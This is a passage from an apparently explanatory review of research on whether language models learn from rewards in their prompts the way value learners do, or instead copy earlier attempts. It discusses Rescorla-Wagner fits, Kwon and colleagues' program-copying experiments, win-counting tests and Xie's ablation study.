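| Also uses the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Uses a learned memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The second row is the best evidence for the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule. In it, a network could have learned any update based on the old value and the reward, but the one it learned was nearly linear in both, much like that rule. If an agent stores only one number per option, the rule seems about right.

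But people apparently store more. Suppose a machine pays 50 and then 70 points, or 90 and then 70. With α = 0.3 and a starting expectation of 50, Q ends at 56 in the first case and 64 in the second, so a value learner is more likely to stay after the falling payouts. People were more likely to stay after the rising ones. In simulations, the first two models failed to reproduce this pattern, while the models with more information did reproduce it. The memory model converts each reward directly into a value without using the old value, and its memory of the history changes how strongly it responds.

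Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to all participants, so part of the memory model's advantage may come from capturing differences between people. Their further analyses make it unlikely that this explains the main result. Runs of a single language model would largely avoid the problem, which makes the method attractive for studying language models.

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people and found that a fast working memory and a slower habit explained their learning better than standard value updating. Something similar could be true of a language model, which can look up past outcomes in its prompt and tends to repeat what it finds there.

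### Copying from the prompt

Kwon and colleagues, who found that inverted scores hardly reduced improvement on programming problems, argue that learning from rewards in a prompt is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. Their main evidence comes from measuring how often a model copies its earlier attempts. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs for the same problem, sampled 500 new ones in each condition, and counted how many had the same structure as the best or the worst of the ten:

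| Contents of the prompt | Copies of the worst program | Copies of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True scores, except that this program's score is inverted | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this program placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Showing the ten programs without scores raised the share of outputs that matched any of them from 16.3 to 34.3 per cent. The share was still about 27 per cent when all ten were scored as failures, and about 30 per cent when the model was told to try something different. On one benchmark, the average score was about 0.24 whether the earlier attempts were intact, had their lines shuffled or contained a syntax error, but it fell to 0.12 when the attempts were at a different problem.

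Kwon and colleagues conclude that the effect of a reward is only about 14 per cent as large as the effect of showing the program. They base this figure on the difference in the probability of copying the worst program when it has a false high score and when there are no scores. The difference between its true low score and a false high one is about twice as large. For the best program, the table suggests that the reward has an even stronger effect. Showing the program with its true score raises the rate at which the model writes it by 1.9 percentage points compared with not showing it, but showing it with an inverted score raises the rate by only 0.5.

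The model copied the best program much more often when that program was placed last, but placing the worst program last made little difference. If the model had simply copied recent text, it would have copied both more often. It may have used the score, or it may have recognised good code without it. Inverting the score of the program placed last would show which.

True scores beat both random and inverted ones in only 14 of 360 cases, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Earlier attempts helped in 147 of these cases. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores should rank first in at least a third of the 147 by chance. The much lower count suggests that many results were tied, perhaps because the model solved the problem in every condition, and ties counted as evidence against an effect of reward.

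The opposing paper, *Reward Is Enough*, reports that a language model's answers improve even when the model scores them itself. This result is inconclusive because the model may judge answers better than it writes them, or may benefit from the earlier answers alone. Kwon and colleagues limit their claim to prompts that list raw attempts with scores. They tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, but no models above 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context.

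### Counting wins or averaging them

A language model that beats chance in a bandit task must be using the payouts, but it could still be copying the letter that appears next to the most wins, which requires no expectation about any machine's payout.

A written history could distinguish copying successful choices from value learning. Suppose the prompt lists ten plays of machine F, alternating between a loss and a win, and four plays of machine J, in the order win, loss, win, win. F has five wins and J has three, so a model that copies successful choices should pick F. A value learner that starts from 0.5 with α = 0.2 ends up expecting 0.55 from F and 0.67 from J, so it should prefer J. The order is the same for any single learning rate between 0 and 1.

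The test is less informative for a learner with very unequal rates. With Claude v1.3's rates of 0.87 and 0.10, both expectations end up close to 1, and a small position bias could decide the choice. The test also can't detect every kind of copying. If the network in Kaneko and Baldwin's construction subtracts the average score before it adds up past answers, losses lower a machine's total, and with two machines the total is always higher for the one with the higher win rate. Distinguishing this kind of copying from value learning would require a third machine.

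Existing results are mixed. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed with one planet after 97 per cent of losses, as expected of a model that counts wins, since a loss does not reduce the count. But GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its choice of spaceship after finding treasure on the unintended planet, whereas a model that copies rewarded choices would have become more likely to. Tasks with complete feedback do little to distinguish counting wins from tracking win rates, because the prompt lists equally many payouts for each machine, so the machine with the most wins also has the highest win rate.

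### When a good predictor ignores the rewards

Kwon and colleagues changed the rewards that the language model itself saw. Researchers who study people sometimes use a less direct method, removing rewards from the input of a network trained to predict people's choices. If the network's predictions hardly get worse, researchers may infer that the people paid little attention to rewards. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) tested this inference on simulated participants whose use of rewards was known.

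In one task, simulated participants chose between four machines with drifting payouts. They updated their expectations by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and in this condition their choices depended only on rewards, apart from some random picks. Xie kept each participant's choices but replaced the rewards with those of another participant. The typical probability that the true rule gave to the choices fell from 0.70 with the real rewards to 0.09 with the replaced ones. The probability given by a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict the choices fell only from 0.68 to 0.56. A researcher who relied on this smaller drop would badly underestimate how much these participants used rewards.

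Llama could still perform the task without the correct rewards because past choices contain much of the same information. Someone who keeps returning to a machine has probably been earning well there. A version trained without any rewards still reached 0.62.

A simple Rescorla-Wagner model with a softmax predicted less well, at 0.57, but its choice probabilities changed more like those of the true rule. This is limited support for simple models, because the participants did use that updating rule. In a second task, where rewards were spatially related on a grid of 25 squares, Llama did better than the simple model on both measures. Neither better prediction nor a simpler model, then, reliably makes such conclusions more faithful.

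When the participant is a language model, researchers can find the correct response without simulating a participant. They can keep the choices in a bandit history, replace the payouts with those from another run, and record how the language model's option probabilities change. If the fitted α and β describe how the language model learns, the fitted model should predict that change. DeepSeek's runs in the inspection game would be a good first case, because a value learner should respond to the new payouts, while a player with a fixed preference for shirking should not.
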